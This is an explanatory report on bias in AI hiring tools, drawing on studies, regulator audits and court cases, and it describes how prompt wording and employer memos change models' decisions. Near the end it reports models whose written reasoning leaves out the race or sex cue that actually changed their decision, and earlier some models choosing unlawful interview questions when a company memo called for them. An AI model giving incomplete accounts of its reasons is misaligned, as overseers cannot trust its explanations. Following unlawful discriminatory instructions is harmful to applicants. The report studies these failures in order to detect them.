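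However, the study compared only finished models. Between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI could have changed the training text and the model's design as well as the post-training, and any of these might explain the difference. Gao and colleagues also point out that the models that favour Black-coded names tend to favour women, as one would expect if both preferences had the same cause. But without GPT-3.5-turbo, the correlation calculated from the published gaps is close to zero (about −0.07) across the other twelve models with both results.

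A better test compares the same model before and after post-training, as Wang and colleagues did for ten pairs of models. Each model chose between two CVs for jobs in 177 occupations, and a block of text on each CV stated the applicant's sex, race and disability status. The paper reports that post-training increased the advantage of women by 396%, the advantage of Black applicants by 413% and the penalty for disability by 152%. These percentages are large because the effects in the base models were tiny. The table shows the effects as the chance that an applicant is chosen over an otherwise identical applicant from the comparison group, where 50% would be equal treatment.

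| Applicant and opponent | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black against White | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled against non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% |

This is much better evidence that post-training matters, but it doesn't show that pretraining left the models unbiased. The base models barely responded to qualifications either, and a model that chooses almost at random cannot show much bias. Post-training made every qualification count for about 3.4 to 4.5 times as much. The advantages for women and Black applicants grew slightly more, about fivefold. The disability penalty grew only about 2.5 times, so it shrank relative to the weight of a qualification such as a year of education. Part of what looks like new bias may therefore be an association from pretraining that has more effect once the model's choices are less random.

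*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also compared ten models before and after post-training, but signalled race and sex with names alone. Post-training moved the models towards Black applicants by 1.5 percentage points and towards women by 1.1. The shift for race came almost entirely from two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Their base versions chose Black applicants 7.1 and 6.5 points less often than White ones, and post-training brought both gaps close to zero. Post-training therefore mostly removed an existing bias against Black applicants in this study, whereas it enlarged a preference for them in the study by Wang and colleagues.

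The studies' results may differ because they revealed identity in different ways. Post-training examples often address explicit questions about race, and a line stating that an applicant is Black resembles those questions more than a surname does. Similarly, Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, found that adding "male" or "female" to CVs that already had a first name strengthened the models' preference for women.

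Post-training seems to have even less effect on cues such as dialect, which don't state a person's identity outright. Hofmann and co-authors reported in 2024 that language models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. *Aligning to What?* (2025) trained Llama 3 and a Mistral model on several sets of human preferences and found that dialect biases from pretraining mostly persisted. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that post-training generally raised the expertise scores models gave people but left the order of the demographic groups much the same. Neither post-training study tested hiring decisions directly, but a model could treat Black-coded names well and still mark down an applicant for using African American English in a cover letter.

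### Age and disability

Bone and colleagues found that post-training had its clearest effect on age discrimination. They changed the graduation date on a profile so that the applicant appeared to be either under 35 or over 45. The base models chose the older applicants 2.1 percentage points less often on average, and post-training added another 3.6 points. The gap widened in eight of the ten models, growing from nothing to 10 points in Granite 4.

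The developer of one model, Olmo, publishes versions from the intermediate stages of post-training, so Bone and colleagues could see when its penalty increased. The penalty was 5.1 points in the base model, 10.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 9.3 at the end. In this model, the example answers used in fine-tuning probably caused the increase, and the later training on preferences hardly changed the penalty. Fine-tuning also improved the model's sensitivity to qualifications more than any other stage did, so a developer could not simply skip it.

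A model may also infer something besides age from an early graduation date. The profiles gave one job title and no career history, so if applicants who graduated in 1991 and 2015 held the same job, a model might infer that the older one had advanced more slowly. An employer could draw the same conclusion. It would still disadvantage older applicants, but the study cannot distinguish its effect from bias against age itself.

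A penalty that many models share does more harm than one found in a single model, because an applicant rejected by one employer's system may face a similar system at the next. Bone and colleagues called an applicant systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time. Post-training raised the share of such applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because it made the models agree more about qualifications. Among the post-trained models, the share was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

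Disability is the one characteristic for which the direction of the bias has not reversed. In Wang and colleagues' study, the twenty post-trained models chose disabled applicants about 6% less often on average than otherwise identical applicants, although the effect varied and some models favoured them. Human employers appear to discriminate much more. A review of field experiments, which Wang and colleagues use as a benchmark, found that employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the employers answered real applications one at a time and the models had to pick one of two CVs. Models also react to indirect signs of disability. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 ranked CVs lower when they included disability-related awards.

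Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation of the disability penalty in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family they tested whose training data is fully public. They examined 110,295 post-training examples about safety. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, sex in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. The difference was larger among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than sex and 40% less often than race. Post-training may therefore have done less to counter bias against disabled applicants. The researchers did not test this, which would require adding such examples about disability, retraining the model and checking whether the penalty fell.

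### Interviews for women, higher pay for men

A model that favours women when selecting candidates for interview can still suggest higher pay for men. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymised CVs and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models, most of them several years old, estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year.

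The versions differed in more than the name, title and pronouns. They also described the applicants in different words. One woman was an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", for example, while her male counterpart was a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the CVs and also combined the men's names with the women's descriptions and the women's names with the men's. For DeepSeek in the role of ordinary recruiter, the result was

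1.47% from the name, title and pronouns + 1.03% from the description = 2.50%.

The name, title and pronouns accounted for about a third of the gap in Llama and Mistral and had no significant effect in GPT-4o-mini. When the models played the senior HR expert, these details had a significant effect only in Llama. The male description raised the salary in every case.

Some of the description's effect may be reasonable, since a technical lead and a people manager can have different jobs. But descriptions are also a proxy for sex. Keita and colleagues cite research showing that letters of recommendation describe women as warm and men as assertive more often than the reverse. Amazon's experimental tool favoured verbs more common on men's CVs. Even a model that ignores a woman's name could therefore offer her less if her referees describe her as warm rather than assertive.

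Both this study and the one by Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, which favoured women for interviews by 1.85 points in Gao's study. The two results do not conflict, since names had no significant effect on the model's salary estimates in this study. It responded to women's names in Gao's test and to the descriptions in this one.

That does not explain every case. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) changed only names or pronouns on 120 CVs and asked seven older models how qualified each applicant was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, and almost all rated women as more qualified. Yet all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. The pay gap was under three cents in the dollar across all industries.

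The models answered each question without seeing their other answers, so nothing made the answers consistent. The questions may also draw on different parts of training. A model can estimate a salary from what people in similar jobs earn, and the text it learned from describes a world in which women earn less. A hiring question looks more like a test of fairness. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that the models overcompensate where they are at risk of giving a biased answer. If so, post-training has changed the hiring answer and left the salary estimate closer to the pattern in the text. Asking a base model both questions would help check this, but none of these studies did so.

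A model's preference for men or women can depend on whether it compares applicants or scores them separately. Rozado had 22 models choose the better of two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for 70 occupations, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women. When the same models scored each CV on its own from 1 to 10, women scored only negligibly higher. An employer could therefore remove most of this preference, or introduce it, by changing how the software presents applicants.

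## How rules, filters and prompts make a system discriminate

An employer's instructions can make a system discriminate even when the system has learned nothing from data. Anyone who can read a fixed rule can see whom it excludes. A prompt's effect is harder to judge because it depends on how a language model responds. Even a sentence that mentions no group can change which applicants the model favors.

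### A rule about age and sex

iTutorGroup, a group of three companies, hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC (2023), it programmed its application software to automatically reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The agency sued in May 2022, and in 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to the applicants its software had turned away. There were more than 200 of them, so the average payment was less than $1,825.

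One applicant exposed the rule by testing it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, describes how a woman over 55 applied with her real date of birth and was automatically rejected. The trade news site HR Dive adds that she reapplied about a day later with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details, and was offered an interview. Collier had run the same kind of paired test at St George's with help from a colleague who had access to the program, but this applicant needed only the public application form. Two applications were enough to raise a strong suspicion because a fixed rule gives the same result every time.

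The alleged rule also treated men and women differently, since it would have rejected a 57-year-old woman but let through a man of the same age. The EEOC sued only under the federal law against age discrimination, but the settlement also forbids iTutorGroup from screening applicants by sex.

No court examined the software. The *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2023), which made the settlement binding, contains no findings of fact and records that the companies denied every allegation. The companies argued that the tutors were independent contractors, whom the age law does not protect. Both sides planned to gather evidence on that question first and on the rejected applicants second, but they settled before the second stage.

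iTutorGroup had stopped hiring tutors in the United States by then. If it starts again, it may not ask for a date of birth before offering someone a job, although it may ask whether the applicant is over 18. A rule like the alleged one could not work without that information. But the graduation date on a CV can reveal an applicant's age almost as well.

According to the law firm Seyfarth, the EEOC's complaint described only a form that asked for a date of birth and software that rejected people automatically, and did not mention AI or machine learning. Many news reports nevertheless described the lawsuit as a case about AI. If the allegations are right, the rejections came from age limits that somebody at the company chose and had put into the software, not from biased training data.

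### Filters and inferred traits

Some vendors have sold software that lets recruiters set such rules themselves. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports on audits that the British regulator carried out between August 2023 and May 2024, with the consent of the companies that developed or supplied the tools. Some tools had a search function that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. The ICO warned that this could lead to discrimination. That finding is weaker than the allegation against iTutorGroup, because a recruiter may never use the filter.

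Other tools guessed a candidate's gender, ethnicity and other characteristics from the application, or from the name alone. Some sourcing tools, which search databases for people who might suit a vacancy, used these guesses to find candidates who would make an employer's workforce more diverse. An employer could therefore select people by a characteristic they had never disclosed, and a wrong guess would put someone in the wrong group. The ICO found that vendors often made these guesses without a lawful basis and without the candidate's knowledge.

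The ICO also judged the guesses too inaccurate for checking whether a tool is biased. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a system selects 30% of one group and 20% of another, that the groups are equal in size, and that the software puts one person in five in the wrong group. The selection rates that the vendor sees are then

first group: (0.8 × 30%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 28%

second group: (0.8 × 20%) + (0.2 × 30%) = 22%.

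The true impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.67, but the vendor calculates 22 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.79. Random errors mix the groups and make the disparity look smaller than it is. The ICO requires vendors and employers to use accurate information for these checks. In a statement published with the report, the ICO (2024) said it had told the vendors to collect this information directly from candidates.

When a vendor supplies a filter and a recruiter chooses its settings, each may regard the other as responsible for the result. The ICO found that some vendors had tried to pass all responsibility for complying with data protection law to recruiters, usually through vague contracts. Its auditors made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. The audits did not cover generative AI, so they provide no evidence about language models and prompts.

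### Neutral rules with unequal effects

Suppose the insurer with 250 male and 150 female applicants rejects everyone with an employment gap of more than a year. If 20 of the men and 36 of the women have such a gap, the filter lets through 92% of the men and 76% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.76 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.83, just above the four-fifths threshold.

The insurer then adds a second filter, which rejects anyone who cannot work in the evening. Of the remaining applicants, 184 of 230 men and 76 of 114 women pass, and the impact ratio for this step is again about 0.83. The result of both filters together is

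(76 ÷ 150) ÷ (184 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.507 ÷ 0.736 ≈ 0.69.

Filters that each satisfy the four-fifths rule can fail it together, because the selection-rate ratios of successive steps multiply. A long questionnaire can therefore exclude many more women than men even though no single question has a large effect. The employer can find out which questions are responsible only if it records how many women and men pass each one.

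A court in Bologna ruled on a similar problem affecting people who already had work. Deliveroo, the food delivery company, used to let its Italian riders book their hours once a week. Riders with the best statistics could book first, and the others chose from the remaining hours. One statistic, reliability, fell if a rider missed a booked session or cancelled it less than 24 hours in advance. The other measured how often the rider worked at the busiest times.

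Three trade unions sued, and on 31 December 2020 the court found that the ranking discriminated indirectly. A rider who stayed at home on a whim lost the same standing as one who was ill, on strike or looking after a child. Deliveroo had made exceptions in a few situations, such as a failure of its app, so the court concluded that the company could have considered other reasons and had chosen not to. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000. The company had already stopped using the booking system.

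If the insurer is worried that an applicant's knowledge is out of date, it would do better to test that knowledge and drop the filter on employment gaps. The ruling suggests fixing the filter by asking applicants why they stopped working, but their answers would tell the employer about illnesses, pregnancies and children, and American law restricts questions about these before a job offer.

### How company details change a model's choices

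An employer may give a language model only the job advertisement, some text about the company and an instruction on how selective to be, without ever writing a rule. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such ordinary details change how models respond to an applicant's race and sex.

The researchers took a little over a hundred real CVs of IT workers and made versions that differed only in names and pronouns, which marked the applicant as Black or White and as a man or a woman. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get an interview. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. In the realistic version, the prompt also named Meta as the employer, gave the job locations and included a long description of the company's culture from its careers page.

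The table shows the published results averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. As before, a negative gap means the model favoured Black applicants.

| Model | Race gap, simple prompt (points) | Race gap, Meta details (points) | Accepted, simple prompt | Accepted, Meta details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −1.9 | −11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.7 | −10.3 | 86% | 53% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −1.1 | −8.9 | 84% | 68% |
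| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.5 | −8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | −1.1 | −6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.5 | −3.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.5 | −2.1 | 95% | 80% |

An auditor using the simple prompt would have found almost nothing wrong with any of these models. When the prompt included details about Meta, Mistral accepted about 34% of White applicants and 46% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of about 0.75 for White applicants. The gaps between men and women were generally smaller and favoured women.

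Part of the explanation may be that the longer prompt made every model more selective, as the last two columns show. A model that accepts 95% of applicants has little room to treat them differently, but if it accepts half, many CVs are close to the borderline and a name can decide the outcome. The two models that remained most lenient also had the smallest gaps in the realistic test, although Claude accepted only somewhat fewer applicants and had a much larger gap. Selectivity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o rejected a quarter of applicants under the simple prompt and still had a gap of only 1.1 points.

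Karvonen and Marks also tested the effect of selectivity directly. They first asked models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before each answer, which reduced the gap in the Meta test to about 0.2 points for Gemini and 3.8 for GPT-4o. When they added an instruction to accept only applicants in roughly the top 10%, the gap rose to about 7 points for Gemini, to 4.6 for GPT-4o, and from 2.4 to 7.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the reasons the models wrote mentioned race or gender.

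A gap of a few percentage points can be serious when a model accepts few applicants. Under one of the anti-bias instructions, the selective version of GPT-4o accepted 14 of 222 applications with White names and 28 of 222 with Black names. The difference is only 6.3 percentage points, but the impact ratio for White applicants is 0.50. Some of this difference may be due to chance because so few applications were accepted.

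One possible cause was the text from Meta's careers page, which praised a "broad range of perspectives" and described programmes for people from all backgrounds. A model might have treated this as a request to favour groups with few members in the industry. Karvonen and Marks therefore deleted the section on accessibility and engagement, which contained this language, and tested Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o again. The gaps in favour of Black and female applicants remained about as large. The remaining text contained general phrases such as "Serve everyone", but these seem unlikely to explain the result. The preference probably comes from the models' training, perhaps from post-training, and details in the prompt affect how strongly it appears.

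Removing names did not solve the problem either. In another test, the CVs had no names but mentioned membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, signalled a Black applicant, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. Mistral and the smaller Gemma 3 model both favoured applicants from the Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. The colleges may also differ in other ways that matter to a model, such as prestige, but race was probably the main reason for the gaps, because they largely disappeared when the researchers edited the models' internal representation of race.

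The tests covered one occupation, left out detailed job descriptions and used models that developers have since replaced, so the sizes of the gaps are a poor guide to current systems. The more lasting finding is that a model's behaviour under one prompt may not predict its behaviour under another. The small race gaps that Gao and colleagues measured in most models could therefore be larger under an employer's own prompt.

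### Memos that ask for unlawful questions

The Meta prompts did not ask for discrimination, but *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) studied what happens when an employer's instructions do point towards it. In the study, 18 models prepared for job interviews by choosing 25 questions from a bank of 200. The researchers classified 50 of the 200 as unlawful under American federal law, including questions about pregnancy, religion, disability and family medical history.

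Nine American lawyers checked the classification, with three reviewing each question classified as unlawful. All three agreed with the researchers on 32 of the 50 questions, and at least two agreed on 48. Most disagreements were about whether asking the question is itself illegal or is only evidence that the employer intends to discriminate. An unlawful question can lead to a rejection indirectly, through the information the answer gives the interviewer.

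If a model chose questions at random, 25% of them would be unlawful. When the prompt contained only the job title, duties and working conditions, at most 6.6% of any model's questions were unlawful. The kind of job made a small difference. For example, models chose somewhat more questions about disability for physically demanding jobs.

The researchers then added one of four memos to the prompt:

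- A hiring manager wants to know about the candidate's home life, health and personal commitments.
- A senior executive acknowledges the hiring guidelines but asks for similar information, often because an earlier hire turned out badly.
- A numbered company policy requires an assessment of health, family obligations, religious observance and cultural fit.
- An insurer or the company's risk managers require information about illnesses and family medical history.

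All four memos increased the number of unlawful questions, and the policy and insurance memos had the largest effects. In the worst models, more than 40% of the questions chosen were unlawful. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose no unlawful questions when it was given only the job duties, but 63.4% of its choices were unlawful under the policy memo, or about 16 questions out of 25. That is far more than random choice would produce, so the model was selecting the questions that the policy called for, not merely overlooking the law.

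Newer models often chose fewer unlawful questions. Under the insurance memo, the rate fell from 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 28.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, 2.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.6% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 chose almost none under any memo. But a low rate without a memo did not reliably predict a low rate with one, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show. An employer that tested models only with the ordinary prompt could have chosen the one that complied most readily with the unlawful policy.

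Nghiem and colleagues suggest that the senior executive's memo had the smallest effect because models respond more to instructions that look like an organisation's rules than to one person's request. But every version of that memo also mentioned hiring guidelines or regulations, if only to dismiss them, and this may have cued the models to follow the law. The study cannot separate these explanations, because the memos also differed in how directly they asked for particular topics.

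Models were more likely to choose an unlawful question if it sounded relevant to the job. Under the four memos, they chose a question about childcare arrangements in 12.9% of interviews and one about the number of children in 4.9%. They chose a question about which religious holidays the applicant observed in 10.5% and one about religious affiliation in 2.6%. Questions about race were rare, and the one about skin colour appeared in 0.5%. A manager reading the list might miss the childcare question even if they would object to one about skin colour.

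People also chose more unlawful questions when they saw the policy memo. Nghiem and colleagues recruited human resources professionals online and gave them the same task. Among those who saw only the job duties, 1.2% of the chosen questions were unlawful, compared with 11.6% in a separate group who also saw the memo. Nine of the 18 models had a higher rate than the second group, and six of those exceeded 20%. The human figures come from only 41 and 36 people, because about half of the participants failed the attention checks. With everyone included, the rates were 5.1% and 12.0%, so the memo's effect on people was smaller but still clear.

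Reasoning before choosing did not lower the models' rates under the policy memo. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 63% to 80% with brief reasoning and to 71% with longer reasoning. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 20% to 35% with either amount. In the test by Karvonen and Marks, a little reasoning reduced the race gap, but not when the models also had to be selective. Neither result supports relying on reasoning as a safeguard.

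Employers may ask a model to write questions instead of choosing them from a list, so the researchers tested this in a small trial with four models. For three of them, 6% to 11% of the questions they wrote were unlawful when they were given the policy memo, compared with about 1% or less without it. The highest figure came from GPT-5.4-mini, which had chosen few unlawful questions from the bank. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 73% of the requests when given the memo. These figures are less certain than those from the fixed bank because other language models judged whether the questions were lawful.

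### What anti-bias instructions can and cannot do

Instructions in the prompt might also prevent discrimination. Nghiem and colleagues tested three reminders of the law. The first was one sentence telling the model to choose questions that comply with federal employment law. The second also named five laws and told the model not to ask about protected characteristics. The third added long extracts from the laws and regulations. The table shows how much each reminder lowered the rate of unlawful questions for the median model.

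| Reminder | Reduction under the policy memo (points) | Reduction under the insurance memo (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Named laws and forbidden topics | 10.6 | 7.5 |
| The same, with legal extracts | 10.9 | 6.9 |

The second reminder was especially effective for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose average rate over the four memos fell from 36.9% to 1.2%. It also worked on people, lowering their rate under the policy memo from 11.6% to 1.9%. The legal extracts added almost nothing for most models, which suggests that the models already had the necessary legal knowledge and needed an instruction to apply it. None of the reminders eliminated unlawful questions. An employer that writes an unlawful policy may not think to add a reminder, but a vendor could include one in the standing prompt that accompanies every request.

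Instructions to ignore an applicant's identity have a weaker record. Karvonen and Marks cite two studies from 2023 in which simple instructions removed most racial and gender bias, and their own simple prompts gave similar results. With the details about Meta, all four instructions left substantial gaps. Averaged over the seven models, the gap in favour of Black applicants was

- 7.7 points with a short reminder that discrimination is illegal;
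- 6.4 points with an emphatic warning against discriminating for or against any group;
- 7.0 points with an instruction to look for hidden assumptions and unnecessary requirements;
- 8.4 points with several paragraphs about fairness, which specifically warned against favouring one group with good intentions.

The average gap was largest under the longest and most detailed instruction, although the differences were small. No instruction was best for every model. Mistral's gap was 4.1 points under the emphatic warning and 13 to 15 points under the other three instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap under the same warning was 10.8 points, twice as large as under the instruction about hidden assumptions. Under the short legal reminder, GPT-4o's gap was 1.3 points and Claude's was 11.3. An employer that changes models cannot assume that its old anti-bias instruction will still work.

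These results do not show that the instructions were useless. Every realistic prompt contained one, so the study did not measure how large the gaps would have been without one. The results also do not rule out that some instructions widened the gaps by drawing the model's attention to race and gender.

Gerszberg and colleagues did include prompts without an anti-bias instruction, though they tested much older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They tried adding a sentence that stated the company's commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion and told the model to evaluate everyone fairly. Separately, they asked models to explain their answers. Neither change consistently reduced the differences between men and women, but asking for an explanation made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. An instruction meant to make decisions fairer can therefore change how likely the system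 is to hire anyone, and the employer may not notice.

The reminders about interview questions probably worked better because they were easier to follow. A model can identify a question about religious holidays as forbidden from its wording and replace it. But a single CV doesn't show whether the applicant's name influenced the decision. Checking that would require comparing the model's answers to the same CV under different names, and these tests gave the model one applicant at a time. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

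The difference also affects what an employer can do without relying on the model's judgement. It can delete the 50 unlawful questions from the bank so that no memo can lead the model to choose them. It can also delete names and pronouns from CVs, but as the test with college networks showed, a model may still respond to signs of race in what remains.

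## Why applicants, employers and vendors do not notice

A rejected applicant may see only a short email. The employer and the vendor can see more, but each usually lacks some of the information needed to recognise discrimination. Experiments show that people can still miss discrimination when they read the system's stated reasons or review its recommendations.

### What applicants can learn from rejections

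Suppose a system selects 30% of one group and 50% of another, equally qualified group, which gives an impact ratio of 0.6. An applicant from the first group has a 70% chance of rejection, and would have a 50% chance if the system treated her like the second group. Her rejection is therefore very weak evidence of discrimination, because it is only 1.4 times as likely (0.7 ÷ 0.5) with discrimination as without it.

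Further rejections strengthen the evidence if they come from independent decisions by equally biased systems. Each one multiplies it by 1.4:

after eight rejections: 1.4⁸ ≈ 15 to 1

after nine rejections: 1.4⁹ ≈ 21 to 1.

Nine rejections in a row would bring the evidence to 20 to 1, but only about 4% of applicants in her position (0.7⁹) would have such a run. Each success multiplies the evidence by 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, which cancels about one and a half rejections. With typical results, the evidence would be only about 12 to 1 after 30 applications, and 1.4²⁸ × 0.6¹² ≈ 27 to 1 after 40 (28 rejections and 12 successes).

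Competitive jobs make this much harder. If the system selects 3% of one group and 5% of the other, the impact ratio is still 0.6, but a rejection is only 0.97 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.02 times as likely with discrimination as without it. The applicant would need 144 rejections in a row. But someone with the results of 1,000 applicants from each group would see 30 selected from one and 50 from the other. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time.

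Even a long run of rejections may have a cause other than discrimination, such as a weak CV, and the decisions are not independent if several employers use the same system. More openness about individual decisions would not solve this statistical problem. Applicants can get around it by pooling their results or by applying twice with one detail changed, as the woman who exposed iTutorGroup's age rule did.

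Secrecy also makes discrimination harder to notice. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards*, a chapter of *Recruitment rewired*, describes an employer whose privacy policy said only that screening "may be automated", without naming the tool or explaining how it worked. The regulator saw little evidence that employers explained the logic of their tools, and did not see them tell applicants how accurate the tools were. One employer told applicants they could ask for a person to reconsider an automated decision but had no procedure for handling such requests.

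Almost all the employers told the ICO that rejected applicants rarely questioned a decision. The ICO could not explain why. Applicants who do not know how a system judged them have little basis for objecting, but an employer might take their silence as a sign that they find the process fair.

The lack of information also makes it harder to sue. Carter argues that in the European Union, people who allege direct discrimination cannot establish even the initial case that the employer would have to answer, because machine learning is opaque. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of their hiring tools, but many publish none. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the audits and notices that do exist.

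### What employers see

An employer could count everyone who applied, but its recruiters mostly deal with the applicants who passed. In the insurance example, they would interview 45 men and 15 women. They might suppose that few women had applied, because the interview list does not show that 150 of the 400 applicants were women. If the 15 women interviewed well, the system might seem to be good at judging women. But a system that held women to a higher standard would give the same impression, because only unusually strong women would pass.

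The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring applicants. In one case study, a tool marked applicants red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review everyone, but concentrated on the green applicants and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-check company, in which 37% of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals in the UK said they automated rejections entirely.

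Employers have a financial reason not to look further. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. Spending one minute on each would take 167 hours, and saving that time is one of the main reasons to buy the software. Counting outcomes by group would take far less time, so workload does not explain why an employer would not do it.

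The ICO's account of how many employers check their outcomes is somewhat inconsistent. In its key findings, the ICO says that many had not fully assessed fairness or considered whether the results were discriminatory, and it describes the few that regularly reviewed outcomes as outliers. But *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, another chapter of the same work, says that many employers reported good practices, including trials before adoption and continuing monitoring. Some of these employers may have questioned a vendor or run a trial without examining the results of real applications. The employers had also volunteered, so they may have been more careful than most.

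One employer in that chapter gave no evidence of reviewing its tool's decisions for bias. It also did not track how often human reviewers offered jobs to people with red scores, so it could not tell whether reviewers ever corrected the tool. Employers that count outcomes can still miss disparities when they pool all jobs and stages, as *Applied and Filtered* (2026) found at Barcelona's public employment agency.

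### What vendors see, and why data are missing

A vendor may have scores from many employers, which makes it best placed to spot a pattern. But it often does not know how well the people it scored did at work. The employer has that information for the people it hired, and nobody has it for the applicants it rejected. In its 2024 audits, the ICO found that many vendors monitored accuracy and bias, but some did not test accuracy properly. *AI in recruitment*, a summary of those audits by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, notes that at least one vendor described its accuracy as just "at least better than random".

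Vendors often lack information about protected characteristics too. Most of the tools that employers described for *Recruitment rewired* had an optional question about demographic characteristics at the end of the process. Employers said they used the answers to monitor bias, not to choose applicants, but many applicants leave such questions blank. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) describes a bias audit that had race data for fewer than 25% of applications. The NYCLU also cites research suggesting that people hesitate to give this information when they do not know how an organisation will use it.

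Missing answers make any disparity harder to detect because they leave a smaller sample. They can also distort the result if selected and rejected applicants respond at different rates. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants in each group, and the system again selects 30% of one and 50% of the other. If the question comes late in the process, perhaps 90% of the selected applicants answer it, but only 20% of the rejected ones. The vendor then sees

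first group: 270 selected out of 410 who answered, or 65.9%

second group: 450 selected out of 550 who answered, or 81.8%.

The impact ratio appears to be 65.9 ÷ 81.8 ≈ 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold, but the true ratio is 0.60. The two groups were equally willing to answer. The apparent ratio is too high because most of the rejected applicants are missing from both groups.

Guessing missing characteristics from names creates the errors described earlier, and New York does not allow it in its required audits. People who do not report their race or sex are therefore left out of the corresponding analysis (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick et al., 2025) examines 116 of these audits and lists missing demographic data among the problems that significantly hampered them.

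Privacy law also discourages vendors from collecting demographic data. Under British data protection law, information about race, health or religion is special category data, which an organisation may process only if it meets an additional legal condition. Guesses about a person's race are also special category data, according to Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report*, although some vendors had not treated them that way. The law does not forbid monitoring for bias. A vendor that collects none of this data avoids some legal work but cannot reliably check for bias.

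Fear of liability may also discourage employers from measuring disparities. An employer that has calculated an impact ratio of 0.6 can no longer say it was unaware of the disparity, and in an American lawsuit the applicant's lawyers may be able to obtain the figure. Few organisations would admit to avoiding measurement for this reason, so it is hard to know how often it happens.

Vendors and employers could at least disclose how much demographic data is missing. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine disclosures, including the number of people whose group is unknown. None requires an organisation to collect more demographic data, so there is no technical reason to leave them out.

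### Stated reasons that omit the cause

An employer might look for signs of prejudice in the reasons a language model can give for its decisions. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this would work for Claude 4 Sonnet, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. They chose a setting in which the model accepted Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White and male ones. On 63 CVs, the model's decision changed when they changed only the signal of race or sex. Its reasoning did not mention either characteristic in any of these cases.

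A model's stated reasons for a decision can be true and still omit the factor that changed it. A borderline CV has both strengths and weaknesses, so a model can justify an acceptance by citing the strengths and a rejection by citing the weaknesses. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in one sentence about religion. The model rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, explaining that good credit outweighed the same debts. Someone who read only one answer would have had no reason to suspect that religion mattered.

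Arcuschin and colleagues developed an automated search for such influences. A language model reads a few applications and suggests details that might affect the decision. For each detail, it writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the detail and one that removes or reverses it. The program compares the decisions and checks whether the reasoning cites the detail as a justification. The researchers called a bias unstated if it was statistically significant and the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

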